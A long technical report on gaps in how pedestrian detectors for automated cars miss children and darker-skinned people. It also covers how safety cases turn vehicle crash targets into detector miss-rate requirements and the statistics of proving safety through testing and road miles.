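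To find out whether the make-up of the training data affects detection gaps between groups, researchers need to retrain detectors with different proportions of each group. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) did this for face detection. Its detectors performed worse on the faces of Black people, and leaving this group out of training widened the disparities more than leaving out any other ethnic group. Training data can therefore affect detection gaps, but the size of the effect may not carry over to pedestrians, since skin fills much more of a face image than of a street scene.

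Li and colleagues conclude in one version of their paper that low contrast makes children and women harder to detect, but find no clear pattern in another. The average gap between children and adults was 18.3 points at the lowest contrast, 21.1 at the middle level and 18.1 at the highest. The study measured contrast across the whole image, not how clearly each person stood out from the background. Based on the percentages, only about 46 dark-skinned people appeared in the lowest-contrast images.

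Occlusion cannot explain all of the gaps. Li and colleagues excluded people who were substantially hidden, and children were still missed much more often than adults. When Wilson and colleagues removed partly hidden people from their test, the skin-tone gap on strict box placement grew slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. But excluding hidden people may understate the gap for children on real streets, because a parked car hides more of a child than of an adult.

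Brandão suggests that children may also be harder to detect because they run, play and bend down. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results count against the point about running, since their detectors did better on people whose legs were apart or bent, as they are when someone runs. They did not separate out crouching or sitting, so those postures could still cause misses. The gaps between postures do not come mainly from size, because they remained and changed by less than 1.5 points when the analysis was repeated on people at least 110 pixels tall.

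The cause affects how dangerous the gap is. If detectors miss children only because children look small, a car will detect them as it gets closer, and the danger depends on whether the car still has room to stop. If detectors have learned too little about how children look or move, they may miss children even at close range.

### Attempts to reduce the gaps

Wilson and colleagues tried giving errors on darker-skinned people more weight during training. With three times the usual weight, the strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, which could be chance, because scores typically varied by one to three points between repeated training runs. Ten times the usual weight produced lower scores for both groups than three times did.

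Additional training on pedestrian images can reduce some gaps while widening others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a general detector, YOLOv12-S, further on CityPersons, a European pedestrian dataset. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap linked to leg position fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points and the gap for elbows fell from 7.7 to 4.3. They conclude that this training reduced bias for most attributes. But the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points, and it also grew at every other threshold they tried. A developer who looked only at the average gap could overlook a worse result for people crossing the road.

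Lowering the confidence threshold also reduces gaps. For Cascade R-CNN, the gap between side and back views fell from 4.1 points at a threshold of 0.75 to 0.4 points at a threshold of zero, which no real car could use.

Li and colleagues suggest brightening images and increasing their contrast before the detector processes them. They base this on comparisons between existing images, not on a trial with edited ones. Brightening a dark image also amplifies its noise and cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) instead proposes a detector for young pedestrians that uses thermal images, which record heat and so do not depend on street lighting.

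Collecting more images of children would directly address the shortage of training data, but Brandão points to legal and privacy barriers. Street images can identify people, and some countries may restrict photographs of children. Developers could stage scenes with consenting families or generate synthetic images, but they would need to show that any improvement in detection carried over to real streets.

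### From photographs to the street

Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, acknowledged that car makers do not publish details of their detection software. But Zhang argued that car makers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that they face the same bias, Government Technology reported. Shared methods make this plausible, but a company's training data, sensors and thresholds can change the result. Some detectors in the study were also far too weak to use in a car. One, CSP, missed more than 60% of the people with skin-tone labels, who mostly appeared large in the images and were easy to see.

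Many robotaxis also use lidar, which should make skin tone and street lighting matter less because it measures shape with its own light. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) reports that lidar-based detectors found more pedestrians than camera-based ones and were less affected by distance. The lidar-based detectors were better at finding moving pedestrians than stationary ones, so lidar may introduce new gaps in detection. Smaller people would also still be at a disadvantage, since a child returns fewer laser points than an adult at the same distance.

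A car also has many chances to detect someone as it approaches, but misses in consecutive images are not independent. A test on separate photographs cannot measure how many of the children missed in one image would still be missed in the next ten.

Even a large gap in miss rates need not produce a gap in crashes, because a detector that misses distant children may still detect them early enough for a slow car to stop. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels feeds a detector that reliably finds people once they are 80 pixels tall in the image. By the formula above, it detects a 1.7-metre adult at 42.5 metres and a 1.1-metre child at 27.5 metres. The automated emergency stop described earlier takes 12.6 metres at 25 mph, so the car can stop for either of them. At 45 mph, the stop takes 34.3 metres, so the car stops before it reaches the adult but hits the child at about 23 mph.

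Crash investigations provide some evidence about cars in use, but each covers only one event. In the Santa Monica crash, the main dispute was about the car's speed, not detection. Counting crashes by age group would therefore not isolate the detector's contribution. Children may be in more crashes because they run into the road more often, or in fewer because they spend less time near fast traffic.

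*Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks* notes that car makers do not disclose which pedestrian detection systems they use. Outside researchers therefore cannot measure the miss rates that matter most, which are those of the systems in use. A decisive study would run recorded drives through a company's deployed software, with all its sensors, its tracker and its normal thresholds. Uber did this for a single crash when it replayed the Tempe data through a newer version of its software.

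For each person, the study would compare how far away they were when the car established a stable track with the distance the car needed to stop. Human annotators would have to find the people independently, because someone the software never detected leaves no track. The annotators could often identify a distant figure as a child or a cane user from later images, taken when the car was closer. The study could then compare children with adults at the same distance, in the same light and with the same amount of the body hidden. Comparing children and adults who appear equally tall in the image would then show how much of the gap between them comes from size.

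The smaller the risk the study had to rule out, the more people it would need. Wilson and colleagues estimated that confirming even a 5-point difference in average precision would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. Wheelchair users and children at night appear so rarely in ordinary recordings that researchers would probably need to add staged scenes on a closed course, though the available test dummies would limit which scenes they could stage.

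## Turning a vehicle safety target into a requirement on the detector

To judge whether a car is safe enough, a developer needs a limit to compare the detector's miss rate with, even if that rate was measured on the car's own software. In one kind of assurance argument, the developer decides how much harm from the whole vehicle is tolerable, then calculates how often the detector can miss people without exceeding that level of harm.

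Safety cases often leave out the calculation that turns a vehicle safety target into a requirement on the detector. Salay and colleagues give an example from a published template. One sample claim is that the vehicle will have no more than 89 crashes per million miles, and another is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not connect the two, so a reader cannot tell whether 87% is good enough.

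### From crashes per hour to missed frames

Salay and colleagues fill this gap with the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Its top claim is that the probability of a perception error causing a crash is below a set limit. Later steps use the rules of probability to split that limit into smaller ones, until they apply to errors that a tester can count.

The developer starts from the vehicle's hazard analysis and selects the hazards that a perception error could cause, such as failing to brake for a stopped car. The developer then divides the permitted crash probability among these hazards and reserves a share for any that nobody listed. To estimate the reserved share, Salay and colleagues suggest using a US catalogue of situations that lead to crashes. It covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, which leaves 0.6% for unlisted hazards. But the catalogue describes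 human drivers, and automated cars can crash in other ways. In San Francisco, an automated Cruise taxi dragged a woman because its software recorded a frontal impact as a side impact, a mistake that a catalogue of human crashes is unlikely to include.

For each listed hazard, the developer multiplies how often the situation arises by the probability that the detector makes a dangerous series of errors in it, and by the probability that such a series ends in a crash. The developer must also show that the definition of a dangerous series includes every series of errors that could cause a crash.

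Rain, darkness and crowding affect how often the detector fails, so the developer estimates the probability of a dangerous series of misses separately for each condition and weights it by how common the condition is. A formula then links that probability to the miss rate in single frames. Testers measure this rate only on frames that match the hazard and the condition, and they count only errors relevant to the hazard. If the hazard is a stopped car ahead, for example, they don't count a missed parked car across the street.

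The case study uses the lidar detector described earlier, which would cause a crash only if it missed a stopped car in at least 14 frames. The longest approach lasts 55 frames.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with a stopped car | One every 500 m | Assumed, at every intersection |
| Missed frames, ordinary scenes | 5.2%, upper limit 6.7% | 1,479 test frames |
| Missed frames, crowded scenes | 4.5%, upper limit 11.0% | 67 test frames |
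| Dangerous series per encounter, ordinary scenes | 0.001% | At least 14 misses in 55 frames |
| Dangerous series per encounter, crowded scenes | 0.2% | At least 14 misses in 55 frames |
| Dangerous series per encounter, all scenes | 0.01% | Weighted by how common crowds are |
| Probability that a dangerous series ends in a crash | 1 | Cautious assumption |

At 40 km/h, the car meets a stopped vehicle 80 times an hour. The limit on crashes is therefore

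80 × 0.0001 × 1 = 0.008 per hour,

or one every 125 hours. For comparison, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, put the accident rate of an average German driver at about one per 100,000 hours. The limit is 800 times as high. The car would probably crash much less often than this, since the calculation makes several cautious assumptions, but the evidence cannot support a claim of human-level safety even for this one hazard.

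Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the limit, although they make up less than 4% of the data and the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. They contribute so much because the data include only 67 crowded frames, so the true miss rate in crowded scenes could plausibly be as high as 11%. A dangerous series is about 20,000 times as likely at 11% as at 4.5%. If the developer collected as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the measured rate stayed the same, the overall limit would fall about ninefold without any change to the detector.

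### A worked example for pedestrians

The same reasoning gives a requirement for pedestrians:

collisions per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a dangerous miss per encounter × probability that nothing else prevents the collision.

Suppose a developer adopts the German driver's rate of one accident per 100,000 hours and allows a tenth of it, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, for collisions with pedestrians whom the detector misses. Twice an hour, the car meets a pedestrian whom it will hit unless it responds. Nine times out of ten, something else prevents the collision after a dangerous miss, perhaps because the pedestrian steps back or another safeguard brakes. The permitted probability of a dangerous miss is then

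10⁻⁶ / (2 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁶,

or one in 200,000 encounters.

To turn this into a requirement on single frames, we assume that missing a person becomes dangerous after ten consecutive frames, or one second. The table shows how much the requirement depends on whether the misses are independent.

| How the detector misses people | Dangerous misses per encounter | Collisions per hour | Compared with the limit |
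|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of frames, independently | 1 in 10 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 50,000 times lower |
| 30% of frames, independently | 1 in 170,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | Slightly higher |
| One pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame, the rest never | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 times higher |
| The same, with no other safeguard | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2,000 times higher |

A detector that misses a person in nearly a third of frames almost meets the requirement if its misses are independent, but one that finds 99.9% of people in every frame fails badly if it never finds the other 0.1%. The requirement should therefore limit how many people the detector misses for a full second, and testers need continuous recordings to measure that.

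The last factor, the probability that no other safeguard prevents the collision, also needs evidence. Uber relied on an operator to prevent collisions in Tempe, but she was watching her phone, so this probability was much higher than Uber had assumed. The value of 0.1 also requires the other safeguards to work in the encounters where the detector fails.

If children account for 3% of encounters and the detector never dangerously misses an adult, it could dangerously miss one child in 6,000 and still meet the overall limit of one in 200,000. ISCaP would let a developer treat children as a separate condition, but children need a separate limit as well as a separate measurement.

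### Why accuracy scores do not give the probability of a dangerous miss

Standard detection scores do not account for how long a miss lasts or how close the person is, so a developer cannot calculate the probability of a dangerous miss from them.

Volk and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scene from KITTI in which they raised the speeds to create possible collisions. The detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall (the share of objects found) is 56%. Their own safety score for the scene is zero because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could hit at a speed likely to kill.

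Their safety score starts from standard measures of detection and tracking. A missed object that comes within the distance the car needs to stay safe incurs a penalty based on the likely injury. Late detection lowers the score further, down to zero if the delay exceeds the time the car needs to brake. The safety score can rank detectors differently from average precision. On KITTI, Faster R-CNN had a higher average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 vs. 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 vs. 0.48).

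The score is still difficult to use in a safety case. Volk and colleagues label anything from 0.4 to 0.6 "good, low probability of minor injuries". YOLOv3 falls in this band even though it found only 60% of the objects. They defined the bands themselves instead of estimating them from crashes, so a score of 0.48 does not correspond to any number of collisions. *EPSM* (2025) presents a newer metric that also weights a missed object by time to collision and likely severity.

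A physical unit makes the result easier to interpret. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* scores each miss by the hardest braking the car would need to avoid the object. For a stationary person at distance R, the required deceleration is

a = v² / 2(R − vt),

where v is the car's speed and t its reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, a car at 25 mph that detects the person at 40 metres needs only 1.8 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the miss lasts until the person is 15 metres away, the car needs 5.9 m/s². Distance, speed and duration all affect the score, because a longer miss leaves less room to stop.

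The paper applied the metric to three systems on two sets of driving recordings. Depending on the system and the type of error, 65% to 93% of errors fell below its thresholds for concern. Even the remaining errors were often harmless. About 90% of the missed cars that scored as critical in nuScenes were outside the path of the car carrying the sensors. They scored as critical because the method considered whether vehicles could physically collide but ignored lanes and road layout. The tests covered cars and trucks but no pedestrians. The paper recommends the metric for finding failures to investigate, not for certifying safety.

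*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether detector scores are related to collisions. Its own score favours boxes placed slightly too close to the car over boxes placed too far away, because the car may brake late if an object seems further off than it is. In simulation, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for average precision, 0.81 for the standard nuScenes score and 0.93 for the nuScenes score combined with the paper's own. The combined score is therefore better for choosing between detectors, but it does not give the collision rate of any one of them.

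Liao and colleagues also try to convert a detection score into a number of collisions. They estimate that roadside sensors would cut collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year by improving detection by 7.5 points. The conversion relies on how much the number of collisions varies, but they use the variation that chance alone would produce from year to year at a constant level of risk. That variation does not measure the effect of perception. The same formula implies that the sensors would eliminate every collision if automated cars had already reduced the total to 1.44 a year. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

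### How the timing of misses affects accident rates

A car may briefly fail to detect a hazard and still recover. Popov and colleagues model this with a car that moves between eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 m/s (34 mph), and whether it needs to brake. When it needs to brake, it either detects the hazard immediately or fails to detect it at first. Popov and colleagues took the rates at which the car moves between states from recordings of human drivers, but chose the probabilities of failing to detect a hazard themselves.

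When the car overlooked one hazard in 1,000, it had about a 0.1% probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving and a 0.12% probability of a minor one. Both probabilities fell about tenfold when it overlooked one in 10,000. Failures did the most damage during fast driving between intersections, so Popov and colleagues recommend improving perception there first. They also conclude that how long a late detection is delayed has a negligible effect on safety.

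That conclusion is surprising, since a delay of one second at 25 mph can use up the whole stopping distance, and the average delays in the model range from 0.8 to 2.9 seconds. The conclusion holds in the model because overlooked hazards there almost never cause accidents. Even if the car met only ten hazards an hour, far fewer than the driving data suggest, it would overlook about 91 in 9,100 hours. With a total accident probability of 0.22%, only about one overlooked hazard in 40,000 led to an accident. In several of the experiments, the model rules out any accident before the car detects the hazard. Salay and colleagues assumed the opposite, that every dangerous miss ends in a crash.

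The model's assumptions suit a car braking behind another car, which may speed up again before they collide, much better than a car approaching a pedestrian in the road. Popov and colleagues consider only collisions between vehicles and count every accident below 34 mph as minor, yet a pedestrian hit at 30 mph can easily die. Their result therefore doesn't justify relaxing the limit on how late a car may detect a person. It does show that the probability of a collision after a miss can change the answer by several orders of magnitude, so a developer needs evidence for that probability.

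### A complete safety case for a pedestrian braking system

Companies rarely publish a full safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides one for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an open-source system that detects pedestrians and triggers emergency braking. The safety case is large, even though SMIRK runs only in a simulator and has a deliberately minimal operational design domain (ODD).

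The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. AMLAS has six stages and produces 34 pieces of evidence. Developers define what the component does within the system, derive its safety requirements, and collect data that match those requirements. They then train the model and test it on data that had no influence on training. Finally, they test it inside the complete system, because a detector can score well on images while the car still brakes too late.

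The SMIRK team drew on work by Gauerhof and colleagues on detecting pedestrians at crossings for its requirements. Salay and colleagues quote an example from that work, in which the rule that a car must stop for a crossing pedestrian leads to a requirement to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. This requirement is specific enough to test, but Salay and colleagues object that the work offers no general way to derive such a requirement from a rule about the car, so a developer could not calculate how many collisions the 50-centimetre limit would prevent.

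SMIRK also includes a check for images unlike those in its training data. Borg and colleagues conclude that they have provided sufficient evidence for the machine-learning component. This claim applies only within the simulator and the narrow ODD. They do not consider deliberate attacks on the system, and the detector's outputs come without explanations.

The team drew three lessons from the project. First, a simulator is especially limited as a source of images without pedestrians, presumably because real streets contain far more things that a detector could mistake for a person. A low false-alarm rate in simulation is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in a real car. Second, detection scores were so unintuitive that team members needed training to interpret them. Third, the formula for choosing the best version of the model determines how the project trades misses against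 false alarms, so everyone on the project has to agree on it.

AMLAS is one of several documents that guide such work. They overlap, but they apply to different parts of the problem.

| Document | What it requires or recommends | What the developer must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find the conditions that expose functional insufficiencies, change the design if the risk is unreasonable, test known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones | How to collect the evidence and when it is sufficient |
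| AMLAS | Build an argument and evidence for a machine-learning component in six stages | The safety requirements for the whole system, which AMLAS takes as its starting point |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Set safety requirements for AI components in road vehicles and support them with evidence from data, training, testing and operation | The numerical limits for each component |
| UL 4600 | Write a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, cover a long list of topics and have it independently assessed | The acceptable level of risk and the arguments that support it |

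None of the four documents sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. A single number would make little sense, because the tolerable rate depends on the car's speed, its surroundings and its other safeguards. But without a set limit, a company can follow all four and still choose a weak requirement.

### When the argument is complete but the evidence is weak

A safety case can include every required claim and still rest on poor data. ISCaP's case study would look just as complete with 67 crowded frames as with 67,000. Borg and colleagues cite earlier researchers who consider it an open question how to tell when a safety case covers a particular concern well enough.

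A dataset can contain very few examples of dangerous conditions. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) gave a risk score to each of 1,000 street images from a public dataset, based on conditions such as darkness, glare, crowds and pedestrians near vehicles. Only two of the images were taken at night, and only three had glare. A safety case based on these images could report a miss rate for darkness, but a rate calculated from two images would be almost meaningless.

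Hüger proposes testing the riskiest images first and stating which conditions have too little data. The detector missed a pedestrian in a risky condition in 98.5% of the 200 images with the highest risk scores, compared with 34% of 200 randomly chosen images. This difference follows largely from how the measure is defined. Only 366 of the 1,000 images had any risk score, so a random sample could be expected to reach at most about 37%. The detector was also very small and missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random sample, which made failures easy to find.

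Another weakness of the scoring, which a real safety case could share, is that it used the detector's own output to identify small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles. If the detector missed everyone in an image, the image received no score for those conditions, and testers were less likely to examine it. Hüger acknowledges that the scoring and the detector may fail on the same images. Independent annotation would avoid this but would cost more.

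The best reply to the objection is that a detailed argument makes weak evidence easier to find and sometimes penalizes the developer for it. ISCaP uses the upper limit of each miss-rate estimate, so a small sample leads to a worse result. Salay and colleagues contrast this with a framework from the self-driving company Aurora, where even the most detailed claims are as general as "the systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design", which would be hard to disprove with data. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, adds explicit "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. For a claim about crowded scenes, a defeater might be that all the images came from one city.

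This reply works only for conditions that someone has listed. If nobody thought of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road, there is no sample for that case, so the lack of data does not worsen the result. ISCaP reserves a share of the risk for unlisted hazards, but the developers have to set that share by estimating what they have overlooked, and they have little direct evidence for the estimate.

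### Driving models without a list of detected people

The argument so far requires a detector whose misses testers can count. An end-to-end driving model learns to turn sensor data directly into a path or driving commands, and it may not produce a list of people. The journalist Norihiko Shirouzu names Tesla and the London company Wayve as users of this approach.

Some end-to-end models do produce such a list as an intermediate step. SparseDrive, the model that Papais and colleagues extended, detects objects and plans a path within one network. Liao and colleagues changed only how its training scored the placement of detected objects, giving more weight to the parts nearest the car. The collision rate of its planned paths on recorded traffic fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, even though its standard detection score dropped from 52.4 to 51.5. A requirement on detection can therefore improve an end-to-end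 model's driving, and choosing by the standard score would have meant keeping the version with more collisions. But the list does not guarantee a safe response to everyone on it, since Uber's software had Herzberg in its model of the road for more than five seconds and still planned to drive past her.

If the model has no such list, the developer can apply the requirement to the car's behaviour instead. The formula then uses the probability that the car fails to brake or steer in time, whatever the reason. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, takes this approach in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He says that a developer cannot simply add data and hope that errors disappear, and that the design must support a "robust behavioral safety case". According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve and the University of Warwick are developing methods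 for this in the DriveSafeAI project, which covers scenario generation, system architecture, model evaluation and simulator validation. Zenzic, a British organisation that supports the self-driving industry, says the project will use Wayve's simulator to create rare situations that testers could not stage on real roads.

Testing behaviour avoids having to assume that misses in successive frames are independent, but it takes a lot of testing. Salay and colleagues derived their limit of one dangerous series in 10,000 encounters from 1,546 frames, but only by assuming independence. The worked example requires that a car fail to respond to a pedestrian less than once in 200,000 encounters. To show this directly with 95% confidence, testers would need about 600,000 encounters without a failure. Most of these would have to take place in simulation, so the result would depend on how realistically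 the simulated pedestrians look and move. A failure would also be harder to diagnose, because testers could not easily tell whether the model had missed the person or had chosen a bad path around them.

Published research does not yet close this gap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that most public papers report better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees. According to the overview, practical systems will probably need additional software to monitor or restrict the model while the car is driving. Researchers have also begun to adapt safety cases to models that combine images, language and driving actions, as in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026).

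Waymo, whose own model keeps an explicit record of objects, argues against relying on a single end-to-end model. Waymo (2026) warns of "black box failures" in such systems and calls its separate layer for checking planned paths "non-negotiable". Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, also says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest AI models still hallucinate. Waymo competes with the companies it criticises, but its point about diagnosing failures is sound because engineers can compare an explicit list of objects with what was on the road.

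The original detection requirement also applies to the checking layer, which can reject a path that would hit a pedestrian only if it has information about where the pedestrian is. Waymo says this layer is also based on AI, so it may miss people. A safety case that relies on it must state how often it misses people, particularly those the main model has already missed.

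## What testing and road miles can prove

To show directly that a car dangerously fails to detect fewer than one pedestrian in 200,000, developers would need about 600,000 encounters without a failure. The calculation behind that figure applies to any repeated trial, such as an encounter with a pedestrian, a pass along a route or a mile of driving, and it explains why developers find it so hard to prove safety by driving.

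### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of failure and that the trials are independent, so one outcome does not change the chances of the next. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures want the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with their result. By convention, they rule out any p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the limit is the value for which

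(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if there are no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a run of 1,000 trials would be free of failures at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That probability would also depend on how plausible different rates were before the test.

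The original equation is more accurate than the shortcut for very small samples. Hüger's 1,000 street images included two taken at night. Even if a detector had made no mistakes on either, its failure rate at night could have been as high as 78%.

Failures raise the limit. The 3 becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 10.5 after five, so after a single failure testers need over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

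A developer who wants to show a dangerous-miss rate below one in a million needs about three million encounters without a failure. If wheelchair users make up one encounter in 1,000, only 3,000 of those encounters involve them, which is enough to show only that their rate is below one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a million for wheelchair users would take three billion encounters overall. If each car has two encounters an hour, as assumed in the earlier worked example, 10,000 cars driving day and night would need about 17 years to reach that total.

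Testing exposes a bad system much faster than it confirms a good one. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. A few thousand miles are enough to reveal a rate that high, but a car that completed 3,000 miles without a crash could still crash about 300 times as often as a human driver.

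### 50,000 passes in Tempe

Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before Elaine Herzberg died on it. Even with no earlier deaths, those trips could show with 95% confidence only that the risk of a death was below 3/50,000, or about 6 in 100,000 per trip.

Human drivers had a far longer record on the same stretch of road. According to the NTSB, about 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound lanes, and the crash history for the previous ten years showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. If traffic was similar throughout, vehicles made about 61 million passes, which limits the risk of a pedestrian death or injury to about one in 20 million per pass. Uber's record was compatible with a risk more than 1,000 times as high.

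The limit of 6 in 100,000 is also too generous to Uber, because it treats the passes as identical, independent trials of one system. Uber was changing the software during road testing. The car that hit Herzberg ran version 2018.071.3pl. If the first digits mean the 71st day of 2018, that version dates from 12 March, six days before the crash, and most of the 50,000 passes would have tested older software. Human operators were also ready to take over, so a pass without a collision does not show that the software could have avoided one without them.

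On most passes, the car would have met nobody in the road. The city counted 66 pedestrians there in 24 hours, on a day when a nearby musical event probably raised the number. If all 66 crossed the northbound lanes and took 20 seconds each, someone would have been in the road for 22 minutes, or 1.5% of the day. Passes spread evenly over the day would have included about 760 encounters, enough to show only that the risk was below one in 250 per encounter. Far fewer of those encounters would have involved someone pushing a bicycle in the dark.

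Uber's log of earlier incidents also contained no warning. It listed 37 incidents between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them, and a test car did not hit a pedestrian in any.

### How far a car would have to drive

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to deaths per mile in a widely cited 2016 study. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, set out its main figures. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a developer would need

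3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about 12.5 years.

Showing that a car is slightly better than human drivers is much harder. If its true death rate is 20% lower, the required distance is 4.97 billion miles, which the hundred cars would need more than 225 years to drive. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. The difference of 11 is just large enough to rule out chance at the usual standard, since the count of 43 could easily vary by six or seven in either direction.

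These figures cover deaths of every kind. If pedestrians accounted for one death in six, testers would have to drive six times as far, 1.65 billion miles without a pedestrian death, to show that the car was no more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers are. Estimates for other claims are of the same order of magnitude. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) cites 6.62 billion kilometres (4.1 billion miles) for validating highway driving.

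Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires the car, its surroundings and its failure rate to stay the same throughout the test. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had argued in the 1990s that even under such favourable assumptions, some targets are too strict for testing alone to verify. They called this the problem of ultra-high reliability. Suppose that an assessor starts with no opinion and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the next n will also be free of failures is

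(n + 1)/(2n + 1),

which is about one half. A clean record of ten million miles is therefore weak evidence about the next ten million and almost none about the next billion. If the target is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, the rule of three requires 27.5 billion miles without a death.

### Adding evidence from before the road test

Developers know something about a car before it goes on the road. They may have verified parts of the software, tested it in simulation, or added a simple safety system that can stop the car. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with each mile driven.

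Nobody has grounds for a complete prior. An assessor might reasonably be 90% confident that the death rate is below some target, but have no basis for spreading the other 10% over particular higher rates. Analysts often choose a convenient curve, and when failures are rare, that choice can largely determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids having to choose a curve. The assessor states only the partial belief, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

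Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the death rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε, and let p be the rate that the test should rule out. In the worst case, all the remaining doubt sits just above p, where it takes the most clean miles to remove. Zhao and colleagues' theorem then gives the number of miles without a death needed to reach a final confidence c:

n = ln[ c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε).

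In their example, p is the human rate and ε is one hundredth of it. They publish results for θ = 10% and θ = 90%, and the other rows of this table come from the formula.

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
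| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts 95% confident needs no road testing, so the result is no more reliable than the evidence for the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on safety systems that do not use machine learning and are simple enough to verify, and on how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be safe. Both kinds of evidence are hard to get for pedestrian safety. A simple system can stop the car only if something detects the person, and few driverless cars have operated long enough to provide a track record. Starting with 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers would be very hard to defend.

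With this method, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. This is because, under the least favourable prior consistent with 90% confidence, the car either will almost never kill anyone or is slightly worse than the limit, and a death is strong evidence against the first possibility. With 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers requires 78.9 billion miles, compared with 4.97 billion in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

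Testing can demonstrate less demanding targets. For a vehicle in a restricted industrial or agricultural setting, Zhao and colleagues consider a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles. Given 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets a goal ten times stricter, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough, while the rule of three requires about 3,000. A warehouse robot could cover either distance quickly. A limit of one failure per 1,000 miles would be adequate if a failure only interrupted work, but a robot heavy enough to crush someone would need a much lower limit.

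### Why some trials count for less

Camera frames are the easiest trials to collect and the most misleading to count. Suppose that a car films 1,000 approaches to pedestrians, with 50 frames in each, and the detector never misses. Treated as 50,000 independent trials, the frames limit the miss rate to 0.006%. But if the frames of an approach always succeed or fail together, there are really only 1,000 trials and the limit is 0.3%. For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of frames by

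1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of frames in each approach and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50,000 frames are worth about 2,000 independent ones.

Miles can depend on one another, since a fleet may pass the same places in the same weather with the same flaw in every car. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where an assessor doubts that successive miles are independent. In its driverless-car example, failures increase the mileage required, and consecutive failures increase it further.

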